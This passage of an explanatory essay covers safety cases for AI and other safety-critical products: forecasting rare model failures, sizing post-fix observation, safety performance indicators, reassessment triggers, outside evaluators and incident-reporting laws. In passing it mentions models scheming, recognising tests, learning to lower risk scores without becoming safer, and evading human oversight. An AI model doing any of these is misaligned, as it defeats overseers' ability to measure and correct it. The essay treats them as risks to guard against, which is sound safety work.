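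Even a perfect simulation can miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Developers can search for prompts that cause failures, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that such a search shows where and how a model fails, not how likely anyone is to send a prompt like that.

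### Forecasting failures too rare to see

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) shows how to learn from prompts that have not yet caused a failure. A model may refuse when asked how to make a dangerous chemical, but if asked 10,000 times, it might answer once. The researchers estimate that small probability, *p*, for each prompt in a test set and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is. The points often lie close to a straight line, so the researchers extend the line to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to cause a failure.

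In this invented example, the writing assistant's developers test 1,000 prompts to see how readily the model tells a user to stop taking a medicine. They measure the values in the top two rows and forecast the others.

| How rare the prompt is | −ln *p* | Chance that the model gives the bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 0.25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 22% (forecast) |
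| 1 in 100,000 | 0.75 | 47% (forecast) |

The values of −ln *p* halve with each row, so they form a straight line on the researchers' scale. A model that looks nearly safe in testing could therefore give the bad advice about half the time on the worst prompt in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on dangerous chemical and biological questions. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it understates the risk. The deployments tested were at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation, and the prompts for both came from the same source. The researchers did not study what happens when users start asking new kinds of question.

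Later tests have had mixed results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applied a similar forecast to 7,725 paraphrased requests, using 30% for evaluation and the other 70% to stand in for deployment, and reported that the forecast could model the risk on the unseen requests. But both sets were random samples from a single pool, so this was a favourable test.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the Jones forecast on prompts from real users that a public dataset had marked as toxic. They measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. The forecast assumes that the most dangerous prompts in deployment continue the trend in the test set. It can therefore be far too low when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks,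 just as a safety case can miss a hazard when it doesn't list the causal path.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training a model so that its worst cases become easier to forecast. In one small experiment, this cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold. They warn that a model could also learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer, so developers should check the model with measurements they did not use in training.

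### How long to watch a fix

Suppose developers believe a fix has eliminated nearly all occurrences of a failure, and a critic thinks it has eliminated half. The amount of use they must observe to settle the question depends on how many failures they would have expected without the fix. This table assumes that failures are independent and that the failure rate before the fix is known.

| Failures expected without the fix | Result needed to call the fix nearly complete | Chance that a 50% fix passes | Chance that a 95% fix passes |
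|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No failures | 37% | 90% |
| 6 | No failures | 5% | 74% |
| 13 | Two failures or fewer | 4% | 97% |

If developers observe a system only long enough to expect two failures at the old rate, seeing none is weak evidence that the fix worked, since a fix that prevents only half the failures has a better than one in three chance of producing the same result. They need to observe enough use to expect about 13 failures at the old rate. If the old model gave dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000, that means observing 130,000 conversations. Waymo's cars had illegally passed school buses in Austin about 19 times in 70 school days, so the same test would have taken about 48 more school days of similar driving.

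Distinguishing a 90% fix from a 99% fix takes five times as much use, enough to expect 65 failures at the earlier rate. All these figures would be higher if failures came in clusters or the earlier rate were uncertain. For a rare and severe failure, the wait may be unacceptable, and the developers will then have to rely on safeguards that work whatever the cause.

### Indicators, triggers and unexplained incidents

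A company can monitor a product closely without connecting the results to its safety case. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, addresses this with safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines one as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and someone has to revise the argument. A count of missed pedestrians with no threshold does not qualify, nor does a measure of how smoothly the car corners that has no bearing on a safety claim. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) notes that the standard requires such indicators in order to detect safeguards that are not working as planned.

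The insulin pump's makers could attach these indicators to their revised argument. The expected numbers come from the earlier invented figures.

| Claim | What the makers count each year | Reopen the case at |
|---|---|---|
| The limiter stops 99% of over-deliveries | Episodes caused by over-delivery (0.6 expected) | 3 |
| A second person catches half of all wrong prescriptions | Episodes caused by wrong prescriptions (12.5 expected) | 20 |
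| The hazard arises in only three known ways | Episodes with any other cause, or with no known cause | 1 |

If the claims are true, chance alone will set off each of the top two alarms in about 2% or 3% of years. The last threshold is one because a single episode from a new path shows that the list was incomplete. Without that row, the makers could meet every target while patients were harmed in ways nobody was counting.

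An incident should count against the safety argument until someone explains it. The makers would put every new episode in the bottom row and move it only when an investigator can show what caused it. AECL did the opposite at Yakima when it ruled out its machine before anyone knew the cause. The rule needs a deadline, say 30 days, or an awkward incident could stay "under investigation" indefinitely. It will also produce false alarms, because some patients' episodes will have nothing to do with the pump, and someone will have to spend time establishing that.

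A safety case can also become outdated without an incident. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument that a model lacks the ability to pursue hidden goals. The reviewers recommend stating in advance where such an argument stops applying, in terms of the model version, the setting and the model's capabilities. They also want a list of events that require a reassessment. For the writing assistant, that list might include:

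- a new version of the model, or a new tool such as access to a user's email;
- a jump in how often the model recognises tests;
- a new group of users, such as schools that want it to grade essays;
- a failure type that the evaluation did not contain;
- the passing of six months, even if nothing else has happened.

Before release, the developers should list the events that would reopen the case, while nobody yet knows which of them will be inconvenient. After an incident, people who want to keep the product running can find a reason why it doesn't count.

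A team can reopen a safety case without starting again. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes a "living" safety case in which every piece of evidence carries a date and a link to the version it came from, so a team can see which claims an update affects. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) also uses measurements from operation to revise the risk estimates, with an aircraft that taxis without a pilot as its example. The makers of the pump could do the same by replacing the 12.5 in their table with a figure from a year of patients' records. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats evidence from the field as the main source of improvements to an automated vehicle's safety argument, and holds that a vehicle in service should always have a valid one. Under that rule, a company that cannot repair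 its argument quickly has to restrict the product until it can.

### Who can force a reopening

Developers still make most of these decisions. After OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks companies should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. Axios added that there is no guarantee OpenAI or Anthropic will take that time, and that market pressure will affect the outcome.

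Outside evaluators now have a better chance of learning when an argument has failed. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have access similar to its own employees', and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto a report. The next month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

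Publication puts real pressure on developers. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it promised another review if changes in the updated public version materially affected its opinion. Someone other than the developer had therefore set the trigger in advance. But an evaluator who finds that a safety case no longer holds can only say so, since none of the announced terms described here lets an evaluator stop a training run or withdraw a model.

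State laws also require developers to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

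Some important incidents happen before a model reaches the public, as OpenAI's did in September. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under the California law and the EU's AI Act. It includes some models that only OpenAI's staff use, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. Whether a company must report an internal incident to a regulator depends on the law's definitions, which a company under pressure will tend to read narrowly.

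A duty to report an incident also doesn't require a developer to reconsider the argument that the incident contradicts. The developer could file a report within 72 hours, fix the one path involved and leave its safety case unchanged. Car regulators can go further, as Waymo found when California barred its driverless cars from freeways until the state was satisfied with the fixes. An AI developer could voluntarily accept a similar constraint by publishing its triggers with its safety case and giving an outside evaluator the contractual right to declare that one has occurred.
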